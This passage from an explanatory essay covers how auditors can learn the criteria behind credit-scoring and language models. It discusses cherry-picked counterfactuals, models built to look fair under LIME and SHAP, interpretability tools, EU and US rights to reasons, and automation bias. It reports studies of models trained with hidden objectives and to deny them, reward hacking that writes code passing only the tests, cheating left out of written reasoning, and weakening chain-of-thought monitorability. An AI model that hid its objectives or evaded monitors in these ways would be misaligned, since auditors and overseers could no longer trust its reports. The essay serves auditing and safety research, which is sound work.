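Explanations become informative when the recipient also knows the model is simple enough. In the example above, the default score rises by 0.43 per unit of debt. If the bank could guarantee that this rate never changes by more than 1 for each unit of debt, then reducing the applicant's debt figure by 0.1 would lower her score by between 0.038 and 0.048. Without such a guarantee, she can't be certain from the gradient how even that small a change would affect her score.

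Counterfactuals are a partial exception. If the bank proves that a counterfactual is the closest, the applicant learns that every file closer to hers gets the same decision as hers. Practical software searches for a close counterfactual without proving that it is the closest, so she learns the decision on only one other file.

The theory covers only tabular data, and its standard is certainty. A developer looking for bugs can use a hint that is usually right, but an applicant who spends two years following the advice in a counterfactual explanation has more reason to want a guarantee.

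### Choosing a flattering explanation

The bank may prefer some correct explanations to others. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that correctly tells a rejected woman she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. The lender doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man.

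Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the one that ranks first under the provider's own rule. But the provider can also choose the rule after seeing the results. In another of their examples, the loan applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. In the counterfactual with the fewest changes, she earns €3,000 more and is a man. If the lender instead ranks counterfactuals by distance, after putting all the features on a common scale, the first is one in which she earns €1,000 more, has a permanent job and is a year older. The difference in distance is small (1.025 against 1.044), but distance is a standard criterion.

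A test of whether an auditor could catch this used counterfactuals for a model trained on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but the method also works for neural networks. The imaginary provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, but avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with all the code found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but checking 100 cases revealed eight in which a better explanation existed.

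Detection gets harder when the auditor doesn't know the random seeds. In 25 of 100 comparisons using different seeds, the explanations that avoided the sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones. The usual quality measures can't show that the provider has been selective, because chance affects them just as much. Even an auditor who has the seeds and can reproduce every explanation can't tell how many other runs the provider tried and discarded.

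A provider can also build the deception into the model. Hinns and colleagues cite work on models that discriminate against real people but look unbiased under LIME and SHAP. Both methods query the model with artificial inputs that often don't resemble real cases, so a provider can design the model to detect these inputs and apply an unbiased rule to them. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude from a survey of more than 300 publications that explanations obtained through black-box access can't be used to certify that a model's reasoning is fair. They regard explanations that make a model look fairer than it is as a risk inherent in such methods, not just the result of an occasional attack.

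### What an auditor can do with queries

Hinns and colleagues recommend that regulators set the procedure in advance for each field, including the method, the ranking rule and how to choose the seeds. This leaves the bank fewer choices but still relies on it to follow the procedure.

An auditor with black-box access can test the network with her own queries instead of relying on the bank's explanations. She can take 1,000 real files, change only the recorded sex in each, and compare the decisions before and after. If even one decision changes, the network relies on that field, whether or not the bank's explanations mention it. If none changes, she can be 95% confident that changing the field would alter the decision in fewer than about 0.3% of similar files.

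Changing the recorded sex on an application tests only whether the network uses that field. The network could still use the applicant's job title and first name as proxies for sex, and this test would not reveal that. The auditor also has to make sure that the network she queries is the one that decides on real applications.

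## Can an auditor learn a language model's criteria by asking it or looking inside?

Suppose the bank replaces its network with a language model that takes each application as text and answers "approve" or "refuse". The auditor can still change the recorded sex and compare the answers, but now she can also ask the model for its reasons. If the bank gives her white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal activity, she can also look for the criterion there.

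### Asking for reasons

Language models learn from text that is full of explanations, so they can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer. Researchers often test whether these reasons are faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and asking the question again without it. If the answer changes, the hint influenced it, and a faithful explanation has to mention the hint.

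Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026) used planted hints to test how well models can explain themselves. They gave two open models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, descriptions of personal disputes and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. The hint was the user's stated opinion, which the model agreed with. Removing the opinion made that answer much rarer in half of the 300 cases for each model and made little difference in the other half. The researchers then showed each model its answer and asked whether the answer would have changed without the user's opinion.

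| Who judged whether the opinion mattered | "Yes" when it did | "Yes" when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, about itself | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B after extra training | 82% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, about itself | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after extra training | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% |

Without extra training, one model always answered "yes" and the other always "no", so asking them was useless. The extra training used tens of thousands of measured examples of how editing a prompt had changed the model's behaviour. None of the examples were designed for this test. The training helped the small model a lot and the large one only a little.

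Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a language model has information about its own reasons that an observer lacks, as a person may. They trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size on identical records of Qwen3-8B's behaviour. The Llama model then predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did, and the result was the same when the two models swapped roles. Earlier studies disagree on this point, but an auditor has no good reason to trust a model's account of itself more than a careful outsider's guess.

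### Tools for looking inside

At each layer, a language model represents every word or piece of a word as a list of thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the earlier example of four neurons that hold six facts, an applicant with yearly pay and a recent house move would produce the activity (2, 1, 1, 0). A good sparse autoencoder would split this into (1, 1, 0, 0) for yearly pay and (1, 0, 1, 0) for the house move. It learns such patterns by minimising

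Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² + λ × Σ |fᵢ|

where x is the original activity, x̂ is the version rebuilt from the features, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. The second term favours explanations that use few features. Another language model usually writes a label for each feature after looking at text that activates it. (In the dispute about neurons, some researchers now argue that the neurons themselves are clear enough to make this step unnecessary.)

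Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how features lead to an output. They replace parts of the model with sparse networks that approximate those parts, then estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. For the bank, the result might be a diagram with arrows from "yearly pay" to "irregular income" and from there to "refuse".

Researchers have also tested several simpler or newer tools:

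- The logit lens applies the model's final step to the activity at an earlier layer, which shows the words the model would favour if it stopped there.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activity at a chosen word.
- Relevance patching is related to gradient attribution, but passes scores back through the layers using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the horse-picture tag.

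### 720 models with known rules

A fair test of these tools needs models whose decision criteria the researchers already know. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made 720 such models by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions about cars, films or possible violations of a safety policy. Each input had ten named fields, such as a car's colour. Each copy learned its own randomly generated decision tree, a rule that checks one to four of these fields in turn.

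A third of the models learned only the decisions. Another third also learned to give honest reasons, naming the fields that the rule used. The rest learned to give confident but misleading reasons, based on a false rule that shared no fields with the true one. For example, a model that decided by colour might cite horsepower.

The auditor was a language model, GPT-5.1. It saw ten decisions by the audited model on random inputs and, in most versions of the test, one other kind of information about those inputs. It then wrote down the rule it thought the model was following. A second language model applied that rule to 90 more inputs, and the researchers counted how often the result matched the audited model's decision.

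| What the auditor got besides ten decisions | No reasons | Honest reasons | Misleading reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

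Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points. Honest reasons matched or beat every internal tool. When the reasons were absent or misleading, relevance patching and gradients improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, and the other tools gave no reliable gain.

Relevance patching was slightly more useful than its accuracy suggests, because it was better at showing which fields mattered than at revealing the exact rule. When the models gave no reasons, relevance patching raised a score for naming the right fields from 61.6% to 78.4%. But a tree that checks four fields has 16 possible endpoints, so ten decisions leave at least six unseen. On those trees, every method was only 57–61% accurate, and always giving the more common answer would have scored between 50% and 60%.

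A much simpler method, which had no internal access, was also competitive with the internal tools. A program searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and took a majority vote among them, scoring between 76.3% and 78.5%. It worked only because Zhong and colleagues had built in the fact that the rule was a tree, which nobody auditing the bank's model would know.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add. The gain in the best achievable accuracy is at most

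√(I / 2)

where I is the information (in natural units, about 1.44 bits each) that the tool provides about the model's decision on a new case, beyond what the auditor can already infer from the case itself, the observed decisions and the stated reasons. If honest reasons already reveal the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help. An impressive demonstration of an internal tool may therefore prove little if nobody checked whether the model would have given the same information when asked.

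### Why most tools missed the rule

Zhong and colleagues wanted to know why tools with full access to a model's activity did no better than having no tool. They measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores for the fields depended on whether a field was part of the rule. The share was 56% for relevance patching, 19% for gradients, and about 2% or less for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders.

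Logit-lens scores depended mostly on the field being scored. For example, colour might score high in every model, whether or not the model used it to decide. Every model had to encode the car's colour to process the input at all, even if it didn't rely on colour for its decision, and most of the tools detected that encoding. Gradients measure how the output responds to a change in the input, which is closer to what the auditor wants to know.

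An AI agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor. It found no new kind of useful signal, and its best version of the auditor beat relevance patching by only 1 or 2 points.

The models were small, and the rules were much tidier than those a real model is likely to learn. Zhong and colleagues argue that this makes the result more worrying, because tools that fail on easy problems will probably fail on hard ones. Their argument is mostly persuasive, but the sparse autoencoders may have been at a disadvantage. Google had trained them on the original Gemma model, before it learned any of these rules, so their dictionaries may have had no features for the new computation.

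### Editing the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most from real conversations. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation. One investigation costs about $1 to $2.

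In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script. A function in the script multiplied a random fraction by its first input, rounded down and added its second input. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The model was misled by the inputs' names, "max" and "min". It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses with those names, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code unchanged.

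The researchers then tested whether internal tools could help someone predict such results. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, it could also use one internal tool up to five times. For 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts, the AUC was as follows:

| Information | AUC |
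|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. They didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and Gemini's AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

The tools usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder gave the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Its other output could be misleading. In one conversation about the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. The name was in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped Gemma from looking up the channel. But the autoencoder's descriptions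 were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

Supporters of internal tools often say their main use is to suggest hypotheses, which people can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for the five most likely causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tools may still help people search large numbers of conversations for something odd.

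An auditor who can edit the prompt and run the model again doesn't need to predict the result. Internal tools would be most valuable where no clean edit exists, such as finding out whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues think their result is a bad sign for those cases too, but they tested only tools that describe internal activity, not ones that trace the computation.

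The bank's auditor has an easier task because she can edit most of an application, as she did with the recorded sex.

### Hidden behaviours that the tools did find

Internal tools have done better in some other audits. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in a reward model, then challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, so it isn't clear how much the internal tools contributed.

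In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or expressing scepticism about any specific law to regulate AI, and trained the models not to confess when asked. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

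The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs through ordinary chat. The most effective tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without access to the model's internals, by using another model to write many varied prompts and collect the responses.

How much internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% for a similar group that had learned from example conversations. The other half of the models had been trained more thoroughly not to confess, and for them internal tools lowered the success rate by nearly 4 percentage points.

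In one of the better cases, the investigator found a model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The count was 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with two of the tools that write varied prompts.

Useful evidence didn't always lead investigators to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators also neglected good tools and wasted time on false leads from noisy ones.

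The audits were looking for different things, which can explain their different results. Training a model to have one narrow quirk often leaves traces of it in the model's activity even when the conversation is about something else. If features about AI regulation are active during a chat about cooking, the auditor has a clue that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues give a similar example of a model trained to keep a word secret. An auditor can find the word by looking for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation.

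In the parameter-name case, the words "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, and the hard part was knowing that they caused the mistake. Pando's models had planted rules, but the fields were all in the input, so a tool that detected the presence of "colour" added nothing. Similarly, the bank's auditor already knows what is in the application and needs to find out which parts decide the outcome. Tools that are good at finding concepts foreign to the input may not help her much.

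### Reasoning written before the answer

Pando's models gave their reasons after the decision. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text may be better evidence, because the model can use it to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, explains that a model can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces its next piece of text, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the written text. Deciding to refuse a loan may take so few steps that the model doesn't need to write them out.

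A model's written reasoning can leave out the reason the auditor cares about, even when the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes which steps a model took from why it gave a certain answer. The bank's model might correctly work out an applicant's debt-to-income ratio in writing without mentioning that her address decided a close case.

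OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading a model's written reasoning usually reveals more about misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and answers. The paper on the same work, *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes leading models as generally but not perfectly monitorable, and reports that longer reasoning tends to reveal more. But when UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) tested for cheating, it found that models often left the cheating out of their written reasoning and did not reliably report it when asked. Karvonen and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary conversations, where nobody had planted a hint.

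Evidence suggests that written reasoning will become less useful to auditors. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model can solve problems without writing down its reasoning and how far it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models got better at solving problems without written reasoning as pretraining improved their text prediction, and with some changes to their design. Their control over written reasoning could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

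*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to be better at reasoning without writing. OpenAI reports in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested new models before release and found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

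Developers may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. It improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and in some ordinary models. However, this training doesn't guarantee faithful explanations. If the bank's model wrote "I will refuse this application" before every refusal, its reasoning would predict the decision perfectly without explaining it.

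The auditor may not get to read the model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 OpenAI gave outside users only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic could provide the full text or a summary, depending on the model and settings, and some of its models showed neither by default. An auditor with only a summary can't compare it with the original, so she has to trust that it kept the details that mattered.

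## Do legal rights to reasons and human review protect the people affected?

An applicant whom the bank has refused may have a legal right to the reasons for the decision and, in the EU, to have a person review it, but she can't query the bank's network thousands of times or inspect its weights, as an auditor might. The reasons protect her only if they are true and she can act on them, and the review only if the reviewer notices when the network is wrong.

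### When is a score a decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

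Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, which makes it unclear who decides whether to lend. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered this issue in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

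The CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no right to this information from the agency, and the lender generally wouldn't have it.

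The ruling doesn't settle how much human involvement takes a decision outside these rules. If the bank's loan officers read every file and depart from the score in a third of cases, the bank could argue that the score is only one input. If a court agreed, the applicant could lose her guaranteed right to information about the logic involved, because Article 15 guarantees it only for automated decisions. So adding human review might weaken the right to reasons, even if the reviewers rarely catch a mistake.

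### The €10 phone contract

The most detailed ruling on reasons is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

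An Austrian court had already found this inadequate, but it wasn't clear what the agency had to add. An expert appointed by a second court recommended disclosing the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value each factor received, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the customer to get a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

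The CJEU instead held that the customer is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the agency must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

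The agency also has to explain why the score it sent her differed from the assessment that led to the refusal. This matters because the Austrian court had worried that a company could give false information. But the customer herself still has few ways to check an explanation that looks consistent.

A company can no longer simply refuse to explain a decision because it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, calls it a first step because consumers still have no right to get protected information directly.

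### Can a bank explain a network it doesn't understand?

The bank can meet part of this standard with any network it can query. It can change the applicant's income in the file, run the network again and report truthfully that €3,000 more would have led to approval.

The "principles actually applied" are harder to explain. If the bank's network relies on the branch code, a statement about income can be correct and still leave out the reason that most needs challenging. The planted-shortcut experiments showed that attributions don't reliably reveal such reasons. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) concludes that it isn't clear what a company with a black-box model must disclose, and that even costly explanations may be approximate. National courts will have to decide whether a few true counterfactuals are enough. A strict court could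 conclude that a bank unable to state its criteria shouldn't use the network for such decisions, but the judgment doesn't go that far.

### The AI Act's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. For a credit system, the relevant articles are as follows:

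| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | provider | a system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, with instructions on its accuracy and limits | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | provider | a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, override it and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | deployer | an explanation, on request, of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026 |

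The first two dates are later than originally planned. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with the December 2027 deadline. Systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

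The right to an explanation in Article 86 appears to be in force already. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendment, explains that provisions the amendment did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. Lenders may dispute that the right is in force, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed chapter.

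The right in Article 86 is broader than the GDPR's in one important way. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes, it covers decisions based on an AI system's output even when a person is involved, so the bank couldn't avoid it by having a loan officer approve every refusal. But the explanation it requires is less demanding. The bank might comply by saying that the network rated the applicant a high risk, that the officer gave this rating great weight and that her debts were the other main consideration. It could say all this without anyone knowing why the network rated her that way.

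An opaque network can probably satisfy Article 13 too. A developer can tell the bank how often the network is wrong, for which groups it performs worse and what a score of 0.7 means without knowing the decision criterion. The article requires information that helps to explain outputs only "where applicable". Technical standards were supposed to make such requirements precise, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

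### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse an application to state the specific principal reasons, either in the refusal notice or when the applicant asks. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet internal standards. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

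Regulation B's official commentary describes ways to choose the reasons a lender gives for rejecting an applicant under a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose she gets 20 points for her debts, 10 for her income and 30 for her job history, and the averages are 40, 25 and 35. She fell short by 20, 15 and 5 points, so the main reasons are her debts and then her income.

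A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so a lender has to estimate each factor's contribution, usually with an attribution method. The resulting list may look just like the scorecard's, but the applicant may not be able to learn from it what would happen if her income or debts changed, as the earlier example of three models showed.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that a lender can't defend itself by saying its model is too complex to understand. The duty to give rejected applicants reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on that statement. But a lender can always produce a list of reasons, and a regulator who sees only the list can't tell whether those reasons determined the decision.

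The American notice also gives the applicant less information than the CJEU's suggestion would. The commentary doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. She may learn that her "length of employment" was a reason without learning whether another six months would help. But she usually gets the notice without going to court, and a specific reason can reveal an obvious error, such as a debt that belongs to someone else.

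### Who has the evidence?

A decision may involve several companies. A bank might send applications, together with a score from a credit agency, through one firm's software to a language model that another firm hosts. Jankov and Piernot argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence it needs. Companies tend to log a service's inputs and outputs, but often not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or the later processing that shaped the result.

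Suppose the bank refuses an applicant in March, the host replaces the model in June and she complains in September. The bank can send her file to the new model, but the answer won't show why the old one refused her. Even retraining the original network on the same files could produce a model that uses a different criterion, as D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with random seeds showed.

The SCHUFA ruling helps applicants when one agency's score largely decides the outcome, because they can then demand an explanation from that agency. It helps much less when five services each contribute a little. A bank that wants to explain its decisions therefore needs contracts that give it access to its suppliers' records, and it has to save the exact model version and settings used for each decision. It can then repeat the decision and test it with altered inputs, although the criterion may remain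 unknown.

### How human review can make decisions worse

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. A person may act on wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Article 14 of the AI Act names this bias and requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of it.

Relying on a good system is often sensible, which is what makes the bias hard to avoid. Suppose the bank's network makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A loan officer reviews them all, corrects 30% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses 5% of the right ones. That removes 30 errors and adds 45, so the total rises to 115. Review reduces errors only if

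e × c > (1 − e) × f

where e is the network's error rate, c is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects and f is the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils. With an error rate of 10%, c must be more than nine times f.

Review is more promising when the applicant asks for it. People who know that their file contains a mistake are more likely to complain, so a larger share of contested decisions than of all decisions will be wrong. If 40% of contested decisions are wrong, c only has to be 1.5 times f. The applicant can also supply evidence that the network never had. These are good arguments for the GDPR's right to contest a decision, but they don't apply when an officer clicks through every file before the letters go out.

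### Clinicians and biased advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations help people notice bad advice. In the study, 457 US hospital clinicians judged whether patients in written cases had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. Some cases came with advice from an ordinary AI model and others from a deliberately biased one, such as one that diagnosed heart failure in anyone with a high body mass index. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays, meant to show what the model had relied on. For the biased models, the maps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease.

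Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the advice changed this.

| Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to biased advice, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. The heat maps contained a warning, but the clinicians mostly failed to act on it. They were answering an online survey and had no real patients to examine, so they may have been less careful than on a ward.

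In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists use a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy, correct suggestion | Accuracy, wrong suggestion | Accuracy over all 40 |
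|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column combines the other two. Since 28 of the 40 suggestions were correct, someone who copied every one would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than that, and only slightly. Clinics would soon stop using a system that was wrong 30% of the time, so the overall figures are a poor guide to ordinary practice. The drop in accuracy when suggestions were wrong matters more, and it was smaller among more experienced radiologists, though even they were affected.

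### Newer experiments

Some explanations may make doctors trust advice more whether or not it is right. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians simulated AI advice on chest X-rays, with explanations that either marked the relevant part of the image or showed similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked image and 85.3% with the similar cases. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time. Marking the image was clearly better at getting doctors to accept good advice, but there was no sign that it helped them reject bad advice.

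Training people about AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half could consult correct advice from a language model on six cases, and their diagnostic scores averaged 84.9%. The other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and their scores averaged 73.3%. The language model is no longer current, but newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, which could make the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

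People can also trust a system too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight on average. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same images. So doctors don't always show automation bias. These radiologists misjudged when to rely on the system, and warning them to be more sceptical could make their judgement worse.

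Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination tended to do better still, probably because skilled people are better at telling which advice to reject.

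Organisations mostly adopt a network when it is more accurate than their staff, which is a problem for laws that rely on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that such policies can do harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting its developers blame the reviewer. The best reply is that an organisation such as a bank can test its reviewers by mixing files with known wrong scores into their normal work and counting how many they catch. If they catch one in five, the bank knows that its review offers applicants little protection.

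### Weapons targeting

Both safeguards are weakest in military targeting. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and a person whom a system has wrongly marked as a target can't ask for reasons or contest the decision in time, so their protection depends entirely on the people who approve the attack.

In *The comparative ethics of artificial-intelligence methods for military applications*, Rowe (2022) argues that putting a human in the decision loop won't necessarily make the outcome more ethical. People may have information the software lacks, such as why civilians are likely to be in an area, but they may also have less data than the software and consider fewer options. They tend to expect what they have seen before, which is dangerous when an enemy is trying to deceive them. Propaganda can influence them, and some have unethical intentions.

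Rowe thinks the most important improvement is for the software to explain its reasoning. A system built on logical rules could report that it classed a vehicle as hostile because it had an enemy's markings and was in territory the enemy was known to control, and an officer could check both facts. A neural network's calculations are usually far too complex to explain this way. Listing the most influential factors may not help much, because combinations of factors often matter more than the factors themselves. Rowe therefore favours methods that are simple to explain, and suggests replacing a deep network with a simpler probability model when that model can explain a similar plan.

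The medical experiments seem to count against this, since explanations did little to help clinicians reject bad advice. But those clinicians saw highlighted regions of an image, whereas Rowe's officer would see the actual steps that led to the conclusion. A faithful list of checkable facts may work much better, though Rowe's short article reports no experiment to show this. A simpler model could also misidentify more targets, which would be a serious drawback even if its explanations were clearer.

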